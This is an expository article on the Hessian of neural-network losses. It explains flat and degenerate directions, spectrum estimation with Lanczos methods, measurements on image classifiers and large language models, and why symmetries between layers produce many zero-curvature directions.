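# Degenerate Hessian directions and informative eigenvectors in the analysis of loss basins

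## What is the Hessian of a network's loss, and what is claimed about its eigenvectors?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function. A toy network has a few thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples. Under squared error, for instance, the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, averaged over the examples.

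Each setting of a network's N parameters is a point in N-dimensional space, and the loss is the height at that point. Training moves the point downhill, ideally to a minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. The loss basin is the region around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* illustrates this with a basin whose floor curves sharply along one axis and gently along another. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* also uses the term, describing pre-training as creating a basin of basic capabilities and later fine-tuning as forming basins for specific capabilities such as coding or safety.

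The shape of a loss basin matters in practice. If engineers can perturb many parameters without harming the network, they can probably compress it. And if many parameters do nothing, anyone trying to work out how the network reaches its answers would like to ignore them. Researchers usually describe the shape with the Hessian, a matrix that holds the loss's second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. In trained networks, the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, from which some researchers infer that only a few directions in parameter space carry information about what the network computes.

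### Curvature in many dimensions

For a network with a single parameter, the slope of the loss L is zero at a minimum, so moving a small distance s from the minimum changes the loss by about ½·L″·s², where L″ is the second derivative there. The larger L″ is, the narrower the valley around the minimum.

With N parameters there is a second derivative for every pair of them, which measures how the slope along one parameter changes as the other moves. These N × N numbers form the Hessian, H. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only stretches or shrinks, so that Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, one can always choose N eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other and use them as new axes. On those axes the cross terms disappear. If a displacement from the minimum has component c₁ along the first eigenvector, c₂ along the next, and so on, then

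change in loss ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_N·c_N²).

In the quadratic model of the loss, each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along its eigenvector. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same quadratic expansion, with an error of the order of the cube of the displacement. The expansion describes small steps, and the Hessian alone does not determine how small they must be for it to be accurate.

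In the quadratic model, the basin is an ellipsoid. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss rises by T at a distance of √(2T/λ) from the minimum, so dividing the eigenvalue by 100 makes the basin ten times wider in that direction.

The top eigenvectors are the directions with the largest eigenvalues, along which the loss curves most. When a few large eigenvalues stand apart from the rest, they are called outliers, and the rest, mostly near zero, are called the bulk. A direction is exactly degenerate if its eigenvalue is zero and nearly flat if its eigenvalue is small but not zero, where "small" is defined only relative to a stated tolerance.

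### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its only training example has input 1 and label 1. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at (1, 1). The second derivative is w₂² with respect to w₁ twice, w₁² with respect to w₂ twice, and 2w₁w₂ − 1 with respect to w₁ and w₂. These are the entries of the Hessian, and they all equal 1 at (1, 1). The Hessian there has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, 1)/√2, where both weights increase together, and eigenvalue 0 in the direction (1, −1)/√2, where one increases as the other decreases.

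A straight step of length s in the direction (1, −1)/√2 changes the weights to 1 + s/√2 and 1 − s/√2. Their product is 1 − s²/2, so the loss is ½(s²/2)² = s⁴/8, whereas the quadratic model gives zero. For s = 0.1 the loss is 0.0000125, compared with roughly 0.011 for an equal step in the steep direction. For s = 1 it is 0.125, which is no longer negligible.

Yet every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1, such as (2, ½) or (10, 0.1), gives zero loss and computes the same function. These pairs form a curved valley through (1, 1). The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is only the tangent to the valley at that point, so a straight step along it leaves the valley and raises the loss.

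Larger networks contain many valleys of this kind. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) considers a hidden unit of a ReLU network, which passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change what the network computes. As c varies, the parameters trace a curve. Its tangent at c = 1 keeps the incoming weights and bias and reverses the sign of the outgoing weights, which in the two-parameter network is the direction (1, −1).

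Zero curvature can also occur where there is no valley. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, yet any move raises it. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* generalises this to w²ᵏ, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero for every k ≥ 2, although the basins have quite different shapes. The local learning coefficient, the exponent that measures how fast a basin's volume shrinks as the loss threshold goes to zero, does distinguish them. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* notes that the leading term at a minimum cannot be an odd power, since the loss would then fall on one side. In a zero-curvature direction, the loss can therefore start to rise only at fourth order or later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a free direction always gives a zero eigenvalue, but the converse does not hold.

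### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, and this allows a useful split of the Hessian. Take one example, with output f and loss ℓ(f). By the chain rule its gradient is ℓ′(f)∇f. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives

∇²ℓ(f) = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

Averaging this over the examples gives H = G + R. The Gauss–Newton matrix G contains only first derivatives of the outputs, so it describes how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. The residual R contains second derivatives of the outputs, which describe how changes to two parameters interact. Each is multiplied by ℓ′, which for squared error is the output minus the label.

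For a network with several outputs, ℓ″ becomes a small matrix that weights pairs of outputs. In a comment on *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Spencer Becker-Kahn worked through this case and warned that G reduces to a plain sum of products of output gradients only if that matrix is a multiple of the identity. This condition holds for squared error but not, in general, for other losses.

Under squared error, the residual term is zero when every output matches its label. It is also zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters, since ∇²f is then zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the output errors shrink as the network assigns more probability to the correct classes, but with one-hot labels they never reach zero at finite weights.

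Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, argued for dropping R more generally. Errors on individual examples need not be zero at a minimum, but their contributions to R should cancel if they are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. They assumed this lack of correlation, with some indirect support. When ℓ is convex, G cannot have negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalue of H must come from R, and the negative eigenvalues they found after training were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. These negative eigenvalues also mean that training had not reached a true minimum, which is one of their reasons for distrusting the notion of a basin. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, adds that large sets of zero-curvature directions appear even where the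 residual is not negligible, so a small R cannot fully explain them.

The two-parameter network shows how the labels affect H. At (1, 1) the output gradient is (1, 1), so every entry of G is 1, and with label 1 the residual is zero. If the label changes to 1.5 and the weights stay the same, the eigenvalues of H become 1.5 and 0.5. With a label of 0.5 they become 2.5 and −0.5. In both cases the direction (1, −1) now has curvature, although it is still tangent to a curve of identical networks and the function has not changed. The eigenvalues of G are 2 and 0 for all three labels.

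### Comparing a network with itself

If the question is what a network computes, labels are a distraction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replaced them with the network's own outputs. Let θ* be the trained parameters and θ any others. The behavioural loss is

B(θ) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over n chosen inputs. The factor ½ follows Matveev and colleagues; the original definition lacks it, which doubles every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors as they were.

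A network is always at a minimum of its own behavioural loss, even if its training was stopped halfway or it performs badly. B is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and at θ = θ* every difference is zero. The slope at θ* is therefore zero, and the quadratic model doesn't need to assume that training has converged. The Hessian's residual term is also zero at θ*, because it is weighted by those differences. The behavioural Hessian therefore equals the Gauss–Newton matrix G for squared error on the same inputs. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives the corresponding result for softmax cross-entropy, where G is also the Hessian of a loss whose labels are the network's own outputs.

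For a network with one output, the curvature of the behavioural loss along a unit vector v is the average over the inputs of (∇f·v)², the squared rate at which the output changes along v. A small step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ therefore changes the outputs by a root-mean-square amount of about √λ·s. If λ is zero, the eigenvector is perpendicular to the output gradient for every input, so no output changes to first order.

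The behavioural loss is also preferable because networks with equal loss can compute different functions. For example, a network that misses one example by 0.1 and gets a second one right has the same squared error as a network that does the reverse. Becker-Kahn raised this difficulty too, and the reply under *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* conceded that behaviour can technically change at a local minimum while the loss stays constant. This cannot happen in regression with zero error, where the outputs equal the labels and the two losses are the same function.

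The behavioural loss covers only the inputs someone chose, so moving the parameters in a direction that leaves every training output unchanged may still change the output on a new input.

### An example spectrum

An invented spectrum helps to keep the quantities apart. Suppose a network has 1,001,010 parameters and its Hessian has eigenvalues of three sizes.

| Eigenvalue | Number of directions | Total curvature | Loss added by a step of length 1 | Distance at which the loss has risen by 0.01 |
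|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.000005 | 45 |

The total curvature, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is 210. The top ten eigenvectors account for 100 of it, or 48 per cent, although they make up about one direction in a hundred thousand. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the average curvature in a random direction. So when a small random disturbance changes all the parameters at once, nearly half of the expected increase in loss comes from those ten directions.

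Half of the total curvature is concentrated in the top ten directions, but the other half still matters. The thousand directions with eigenvalue 0.1 together hold exactly as much curvature as the top ten, though they would look insignificant in a plot of the spectrum. A step of length 1 along any one of the million smallest directions barely changes the loss, but moving that far along all of them at once raises it by ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 5, as much as a unit step along a top eigenvector. The combined displacement is then 1,000 units long, and the quadratic model may not hold at that distance.

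### From the spectrum to the information

The argument about informative eigenvectors has four steps:

1. Most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are near zero.
2. Moving the parameters along those eigenvectors leaves the network's function nearly unchanged.
3. The few top eigenvectors therefore hold the information about what the network computes.
4. So one can compare basins, and count a network's effective parameters, through the top eigenvectors alone.

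The oldest of these claims is that most of the eigenvalues are near zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reported that the Hessian of a small trained network was "extremely singular", and that adding hidden units made it more so. Ten years later, Arjevani describes the same pattern of a large bulk near zero with a few isolated outliers. Some authors make a stronger claim. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), for example, summarises earlier studies as finding that the vast majority of eigenvalues are *zero*. The difference between near-zero and zero matters because the example spectrum has a million tiny eigenvalues but no exactly degenerate directions.

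Sagun and colleagues wrote that most directions in weight space are locally flat, with little or no change in the loss except along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. This claim covers only small movements. Over larger ones, the loss can rise even along a flat direction, as it does by s⁴/8 in the two-parameter network. A claim about the loss also supports a conclusion about the network's function only if the loss is the behavioural loss or the training error is zero.

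*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) argues that because the spectrum decays quickly, an approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix by its leading eigenvectors should capture most of the relevant information. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) claims more specifically that a classifier's top eigenvectors characterise its decision boundary, the border in input space between one predicted class and another, and that the number of outliers in the spectrum is proportional to the boundary's complexity. Neither claim follows from the spectrum alone. A large eigenvalue shows that the outputs, or the loss, respond strongly to a disturbance in the direction of its eigenvector. But a direction with a small eigenvalue can still matter if training has moved the parameters a long way along it.

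The reasoning in the final step, about counting, is exact in one case. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a network in which some parameters each add a quadratic term to the loss and the others do not affect it. The number of nonzero eigenvalues then equals the number of parameters that affect the loss. In the example spectrum, this rule would count all 1,001,010 eigenvalues. Treating eigenvalues below 0.001 as zero reduces the count to 1,010, and raising the threshold to 1 reduces it to ten.

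## How many directions are nearly flat in real networks?

Counting flat directions requires the Hessian's eigenvalues, but for all except the smallest networks the Hessian is too big to store in memory. A network with 28 million parameters has a Hessian with 784 trillion entries, which would take up about three petabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore estimate the spectrum without forming the matrix. They can estimate the largest eigenvalues well this way, but they cannot tell whether a tiny eigenvalue is zero.

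### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

A computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector v fairly cheaply, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. It is enough to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

For a two-parameter network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², we can estimate the Hessian-vector product Hv at the point (1, 1) using v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01. The gradient is (0.01, 0.0101) at (1.01, 1) and (−0.01, −0.0099) at (0.99, 1). Subtracting the second gradient from the first and dividing by 2ε = 0.02 gives (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian.

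In a large network, one Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. If the step ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, subtracting two nearly equal gradients leaves mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tried several step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Clear outliers appeared in the spectrum for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers.

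Differentiating the gradient a second time avoids ε, but Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that the fast attention routines in modern language models usually don't support second derivatives. Finding even the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products. Kalra and colleagues write that most studies of this eigenvalue have therefore kept to networks of around ten million parameters.

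### From products to a spectrum

Repeated multiplication by H turns almost any vector towards the top eigenvectors, which makes the large eigenvalues easy to find and the small ones hard. In the example spectrum, a random vector has on average 0.001 per cent of its squared length along the top ten eigenvectors and 99.9 per cent along the million with the smallest eigenvalues. After one multiplication by H, 99 per cent of the squared length is along the top ten and about one ten-millionth is along the million.

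The Lanczos method, which dates from 1950, gets more information from each multiplication by H. It starts from one vector, multiplies it by H, removes the result's components along the earlier vectors, and repeats this m times. A small m × m matrix, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it, represents the action of H on these m vectors. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate those of H. Each Ritz value has a weight, and the weights add up to one.

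If the starting vector is random, each Ritz value's weight indicates how many eigenvalues it represents. Each of the N eigenvectors has an expected share of 1/N of the vector's squared length, so in a network with a million parameters, a Ritz value with weight 0.001 represents about a thousand eigenvalues. *PyHessian* (2019), a software package for such measurements, then replaces each Ritz value with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density, as part of a procedure called stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

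*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains that a few random vectors are enough to describe a spectrum with millions of eigenvalues, as long as the estimate varies little from one vector to the next. For a group of k eigenvalues, the relative variation of the total weight is about √(2/k). In the example spectrum, that is 0.14 per cent for the million smallest eigenvalues and 45 per cent for the top ten. A single vector therefore measures the size of the bulk very accurately but the weight of the outliers poorly. In real networks, however, the outliers differ in size and Lanczos finds the largest ones individually, so one can count them.

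A Ritz value in the bulk of the spectrum represents many eigenvalues and shows only roughly how they are spread. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, ten steps reach about 1/100 of the largest eigenvalue, and 1,200 steps reach about 1/1,400,000. When the Hessian also has large negative eigenvalues, the method has to find both ends of the spectrum first, which effectively halves m.

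Taking more Lanczos steps accurately requires a lot of memory. Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular, and the method then finds the same large eigenvalue again and adds a spurious copy, called a "ghost". Keeping every earlier vector and correcting each new one against them all prevents this. For a model with 150 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes to hold the 1,200 vectors, spread over 16 graphics processors. This is impractical for much larger models, so the largest models have had the coarsest measurements. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) found several ghosts after 25 uncorrected steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and so recommends fewer than 20 steps, often only ten.

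### Small networks and image classifiers

The first studies used networks small enough to compute the Hessian's eigenvalues exactly. In a 2016 paper, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clusters of points. At every size, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, and adding parameters only added more eigenvalues at or near zero. Widening the clusters until they began to merge increased the top two eigenvalues by more than those eigenvalues varied across 5,000 runs from different random starting points. From this and similar tests on images of handwritten digits, they concluded that the bulk of eigenvalues near zero depends on the size of the model and that the outliers depend on the data.

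In 2017, Sagun and colleagues extended the exact calculations to networks of about 5,000 parameters. When they increased the number of hidden units from 10 to 70 on a fixed set of 1,000 images of digits, the large end of the spectrum kept its shape and the *fraction* of negative eigenvalues stayed the same. They then trained networks on data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, and in their plots the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes.

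The results in their appendix are less tidy, because the number of outliers depended on the counting rule even though every eigenvalue was known exactly. They used three rules: the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio between neighbours, and a threshold at the "elbow" where the curve bends. For one network with 20 classes and ReLU units, these rules gave 4, 21 and 21 outliers. For a similar network with tanh units, the gap rule gave 3 and the ratio rule 4.

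It was also unclear whether these results would hold in a network of practical size. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) noted that the earlier networks had thousands of parameters, while leading image classifiers had tens or hundreds of millions. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) measured the Hessian eigenvalues of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, and found the same overall pattern, with a large concentration at zero and roughly one outlier per class. The number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes because the outliers come from differences between the classes' average gradients. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes through the training data.

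In Papyan's account, a typical classifier with C classes also has an intermediate group of C(C − 1) eigenvalues between the outliers and the bulk. These sometimes appear as separate spikes and sometimes merge into a "mini-bulk" beyond the main bulk. With ten classes, one could reasonably count either 10 outliers or 100, depending on whether the intermediate group is included.

### Language models

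A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. If the pattern from image classifiers carried over directly, its Hessian would have thousands of outlier eigenvalues.

Granziol measured the Hessian of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model that had been further trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. On a sample of Wikipedia text, ten Lanczos steps gave ten Ritz values, nine of which were in the thousands or tens of thousands, some positive and some negative. The weights of these nine add up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to around 50 steep directions in a model of this size. The tenth Ritz value, 0.0145, had nearly all the weight. On a sample of news articles, there were about 26 steep directions, and the Ritz value with nearly all the weight was 0.0000011.

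The measurement gives a rough count of the extremely steep directions, about fifty out of 70 billion, but it cannot show that the others are flat. The largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of about 82,000, so ten steps could not resolve eigenvalues with magnitudes below about 800. Any number of directions with a curvature of 10 or 100 could be hidden in the central value, and those would count as steep on the example spectrum's scale.

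It also can't show that they are *exactly* flat. Granziol raises this point, noting that 0.0000011 is roughly ten times the relative precision of 32-bit numbers. Even that margin is doubtful, because the standard worst-case bound on rounding errors in the Lanczos method grows with the largest eigenvalue, and for this model it allows an error of about 0.01. The distinction matters in theory, where, as Granziol puts it, "quite flat and flat are very different", but it hardly matters for compressing a model, since removing a very flat direction has little effect on the loss.

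The largest model with a published estimate is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, which Granziol and Juarev measured using gradient differences. They again took only ten Lanczos steps, without correcting the vectors against earlier ones, and used passages of only 64 tokens. The spectrum had extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on and lacked the resources to repeat the test with different amounts of text. The estimate shows that a model this large can be measured, but it is too coarse to count the nearly flat directions.

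Large negative eigenvalues are surprising in a trained model because they mean that moving in some direction would lower the loss steeply. One explanation is that the model is not at a minimum for the text used to measure them. Granziol's results for Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, fit this explanation. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample of the model's own training data, but the large ones remained on text from another dataset. The behavioural loss avoids this problem for any text.

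A modest sample of text seems to be enough to estimate the spectrum when it resembles the training data. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times more text from Pythia-160M's own training data and found hardly any change in the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues also saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, even among the smallest eigenvalues they could resolve. It is less certain whether a modest sample is enough for other text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol found more outliers as the sample of news articles grew.

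### Treating layers separately

One shortcut for large models is to ignore the interactions between layers, compute a separate, much smaller Hessian for each layer and combine the results. This treats the full matrix as block-diagonal, with nonzero entries only for pairs of parameters in the same layer. Many practical methods make some version of this assumption, including K-FAC, which speeds up training, and GPTQ, which compresses a trained model by storing its parameters at lower precision.

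In the two-parameter network, which has one weight in each layer, removing the two Hessian entries that link the layers changes the eigenvalues at (1, 1) from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. The flat direction disappears because it involves increasing one weight while decreasing the other. When the full Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, a direction that is exactly flat within one layer is also flat in the full matrix, but a layer-by-layer count misses every flat direction that requires changing weights in several layers together.

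Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption on Qwen-0.6B, a language model whose parameters they divided into 28 blocks, one per layer. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and looked at the part of the result that belonged to one layer. They then set the vector to zero outside that layer, multiplied again and compared the same part. If the layers did not interact, the two results would be identical. The average relative error was 0.94, and the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.31. By relative error, the layer-by-layer approximation was only slightly better than predicting zero for every entry, which would have given an error of 1.

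They also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on code. For this model, the relative error was 1.21, and the cosine similarity was about zero except in the final layer, where it was substantially higher. The average difference between the two products was only 0.004, less than the error of about 0.01 that Granziol and Juarev give as typical for 16-bit arithmetic. If they used that precision, numerical noise could account for much of the disagreement.

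*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites work that reached the opposite conclusion, finding nearly block-diagonal Hessians in the small language models GPT-2 and OPT-125M. The two findings may be compatible, because a test with a random vector combines contributions from all the layers. If those contributions are roughly independent, the error of 0.94 on Qwen-0.6B means that a layer's own block supplies about 12 per cent of the squared length of the result, and each of the other 27 supplies about 3 per cent. A typical entry outside the diagonal blocks would then be about half as large as one inside them. The diagonal blocks would still stand out in a plot of the matrix, even though the other blocks together contribute more to the result.

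Individual layers can also have familiar-looking spectra even when the layers aren't independent. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found one outlier eigenvalue per class in almost every layer of two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18. This is evidence about what each layer responds to, but it doesn't show how strongly the layers interact.

### Smooth decay and the choice of a cut-off

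The coarse measurements all suggest two groups of eigenvalues, a few large ones and a mass near zero. Finer measurements show that the eigenvalues inside that mass also follow a pattern. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that the spectra of well-trained image classifiers and language models follow a power law. If one ranks the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, the one at rank i is roughly

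λᵢ = λ₁ / iᵅ,

where the exponent α says how quickly they shrink. With α = 1, for instance, the hundredth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first. Granziol and Juarev note that such findings have so far been limited to models with fewer than a billion parameters.

The most detailed evidence comes from the 1,200-step measurement by Meterez and colleagues. Their language model had 168 million parameters, including those that convert tokens to and from numbers, and they resolved eigenvalues over about six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often split into a head, with about as many eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), and a tail that followed a power law. In the tail, α was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The tail's shape hardly depended on the batch size, the number of examples per training step. Meterez and colleagues compared tails only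 up to the ten-millionth eigenvalue, so the evidence for a power law does not cover most of the 168 million directions.

Eigenvalues that follow a power law can easily look like two separate groups in a histogram. Suppose a network with 168 million parameters has eigenvalues λ₁/i, and the histogram has 100 equal bars from zero to λ₁. All but about a hundred of the eigenvalues fall into the first bar, which forms a spike near zero. The largest few, at λ₁, λ₁/2, λ₁/3 and so on, are far enough apart to look like outliers, although nothing separates them from the rest as a group. Plotted against i on logarithmic axes, the same eigenvalues lie on a straight line.

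The next table compares the example spectrum, which has wide gaps, with two power laws that also start at 10. Their exponents are close to those Meterez and colleagues found in the tail, although a real spectrum would not follow a single exponent throughout.

| Cut-off | Eigenvalues at or above it in the example spectrum | With λᵢ = 10/i | With λᵢ = 10/i^0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
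| 0.01 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,010 | 100,000 | 49 million |

In the example spectrum, the cut-off can move anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1 without changing the count, because there are no eigenvalues in that range. Under a power law, every change in the cut-off changes the count. With an exponent of 1, a cut-off ten times smaller gives ten times as many steep directions, and with an exponent of 0.65 it gives about 35 times as many. Uncertainty about the exponent also matters, because at a cut-off of 0.0001 the counts from the two power laws differ by a factor of nearly 500.

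Some spectra have an edge between the head and the tail. In the model that Meterez and colleagues measured, the head contains about 8,000 directions, or one in 20,000. But they saw a clear split only in models trained with small or medium batches. The tail also declines gradually and contains far more directions than the head, so the edge doesn't cleanly separate the nearly flat directions from the rest.

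Tang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a power-law spectrum implies a robust low-dimensional subspace, a small set of directions that accounts for most of the curvature. The size of this set depends on how much of the curvature it must account for. If the eigenvalues follow λ₁/i and the network has 168 million parameters, the top ten directions account for 15 per cent of the total, the top 10,000 for half, and the top million for 74 per cent, which leaves about a quarter for the other 167 million. Ten thousand is a tiny fraction of the parameters, but about a thousand times the ten or so outliers of a small image classifier.

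The cut-off therefore has to be based on the distance one intends to move and the increase in loss one will accept, rather than on the spectrum itself. In the quadratic model, keeping the increase to at most 0.01 over a step of length 1 requires an eigenvalue no larger than 0.02. If the i-th eigenvalue is 10/i, about 500 directions exceed that limit. For a step of length 10, the limit falls to 0.0002, and about 50,000 directions exceed it.

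## Why are so many directions flat or nearly flat?

A network trained on a few examples has flat directions because the examples don't determine all of its parameters. This doesn't explain why most of the Hessian's eigenvalues stay near zero even when the examples outnumber the parameters. Two papers from 2026 look for the reason in the network itself, where a change in one layer often makes no difference to the output, or another layer can undo it.

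### Counting examples

In a network with one output, each example adds a multiple of ∇f∇fᵀ to the Gauss–Newton matrix G. Each such term turns every vector into a multiple of ∇f, so its rank is at most one. A sum of n such matrices has rank at most n. With C outputs, each example contributes at most C gradients, so

rank of G ≤ nC, and G has at least N − nC zero eigenvalues.

In 2017 Sagun and colleagues suggested that the one-output version of this bound might explain the bulk. For example, a network with 10,000 parameters, one output and 1,000 training examples has at least 9,000 exactly degenerate directions in G, regardless of its architecture or what it has learned. For a classifier that ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, each example adds at most C − 1 to the rank of G, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

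Redundant data should further reduce the number of large eigenvalues. If the examples in each class have almost the same gradient, G has about one large eigenvalue per class, and the rest of its n nonzero eigenvalues are small.

The bound is on G and applies to the Hessian only to the extent that the residual R is negligible. For classification, Sagun and colleagues took f to be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so that each example counts once regardless of the number of classes. With this choice, ℓ = −log f and ℓ′ = −1/f, which approaches −1 as the fit improves. Unlike under squared error, a good fit therefore does not make R small by itself.

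### When different inputs have dependent gradients

The rank of G can also be lower than the number of examples, and Hebbar (2022) set out to explain when this happens in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. Hebbar calls the gradient of the network's output on a given input a behavioural gradient. The parameter settings that give the same outputs on all n training inputs form a surface. Moving along this surface changes none of those outputs, so the behavioural gradients are perpendicular to it. The surface has N − n dimensions if the n gradients are linearly independent, and can have more if some are linear combinations of the others, because they then rule out fewer directions. In regression with zero error, the rank of the Hessian equals the number of linearly independent behavioural gradients.

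Hebbar proposes that many directions are flat because networks discard information. Suppose m inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The computation after that layer is then the same for all of them, so their gradients are identical for the later parameters and can differ only for the earlier ones. If there are p earlier parameters, the m gradients span at most p + 1 dimensions, one for the part they share and p for their differences. With 100 such inputs and 50 earlier parameters, at least 49 of the gradients are redundant. ReLUs strengthen the effect, because when a unit outputs zero, the gradient for the weights feeding into it is often zero.

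In the comments, Becker-Kahn questioned the reverse inference from low rank to lost information, and Hebbar asked for a mechanism that produces low rank without losing information. The two-parameter network provides one. On input x, its output is w₁w₂x and its gradient is x·(w₂, w₁). The gradients for all inputs are parallel, so G has rank one no matter how many examples are used. But the network loses no information as long as neither weight is zero, because different inputs then give different values in both the hidden layer and the output.

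Hebbar's own experiments also weakened the case. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the surface was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. A later update reported that the more overparameterised the network was, the less likely training was to reach a solution whose Hessian had less than full rank. Because these networks have more parameters than examples, "full rank" must mean a rank equal to the number of examples. The surplus of parameters would then be enough to explain their flat directions, without any loss of information.

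Arjevani raises a more basic objection to the counting argument. The large bulk of eigenvalues near zero persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution and is equivalent to having infinitely many examples. In these cases N − nC is negative, so the bound is trivial. The gradients can still be linearly dependent, as they are in the two-parameter network, but we then need another explanation for why they stay in a small subspace however many inputs are added.

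### Changes that cancel between layers

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, offer such a reason. Take a network with d inputs, d hidden units and C outputs, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any invertible d × d matrix M,

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) = W₂W₁,

so multiplying the first layer by M and the second by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Now let M be close to the identity, M = I + αA, where A is any d × d matrix and α is tiny. To first order, W₁ changes by αAW₁ and W₂ by −αW₂A. The output changes by

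αW₂AW₁x − αW₂AW₁x = 0

for every input x. The direction (AW₁, −W₂A) is therefore perpendicular to every output gradient and has eigenvalue zero in G, regardless of the data.

The matrix A has d² entries, and if W₁ is invertible, different choices of A give different directions, so there are at least d² zero eigenvalues. The function depends only on the product W₂W₁, which has dC entries, and changing W₂ alone can alter this product in any way. If the inputs vary in all d dimensions, every change to the product changes the outputs, so exactly dC eigenvalues are positive and the other d² are zero.

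Kühn and Rosenow consider a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. It has 460 parameters, 400 in the first layer and 60 in the second. The Hessian has eigenvalue zero in 400 directions and nonzero eigenvalues in the other 60. Of the 400 zero-eigenvalue directions, 20 rescale a single hidden unit, 190 rotate a pair of hidden units into each other, and 190 stretch one mixture of two units while shrinking another. In the smallest case, the two-parameter network with d = C = 1, A is a single number and the zero direction at (1, 1) is (w₁, −w₂) = (1, −1).

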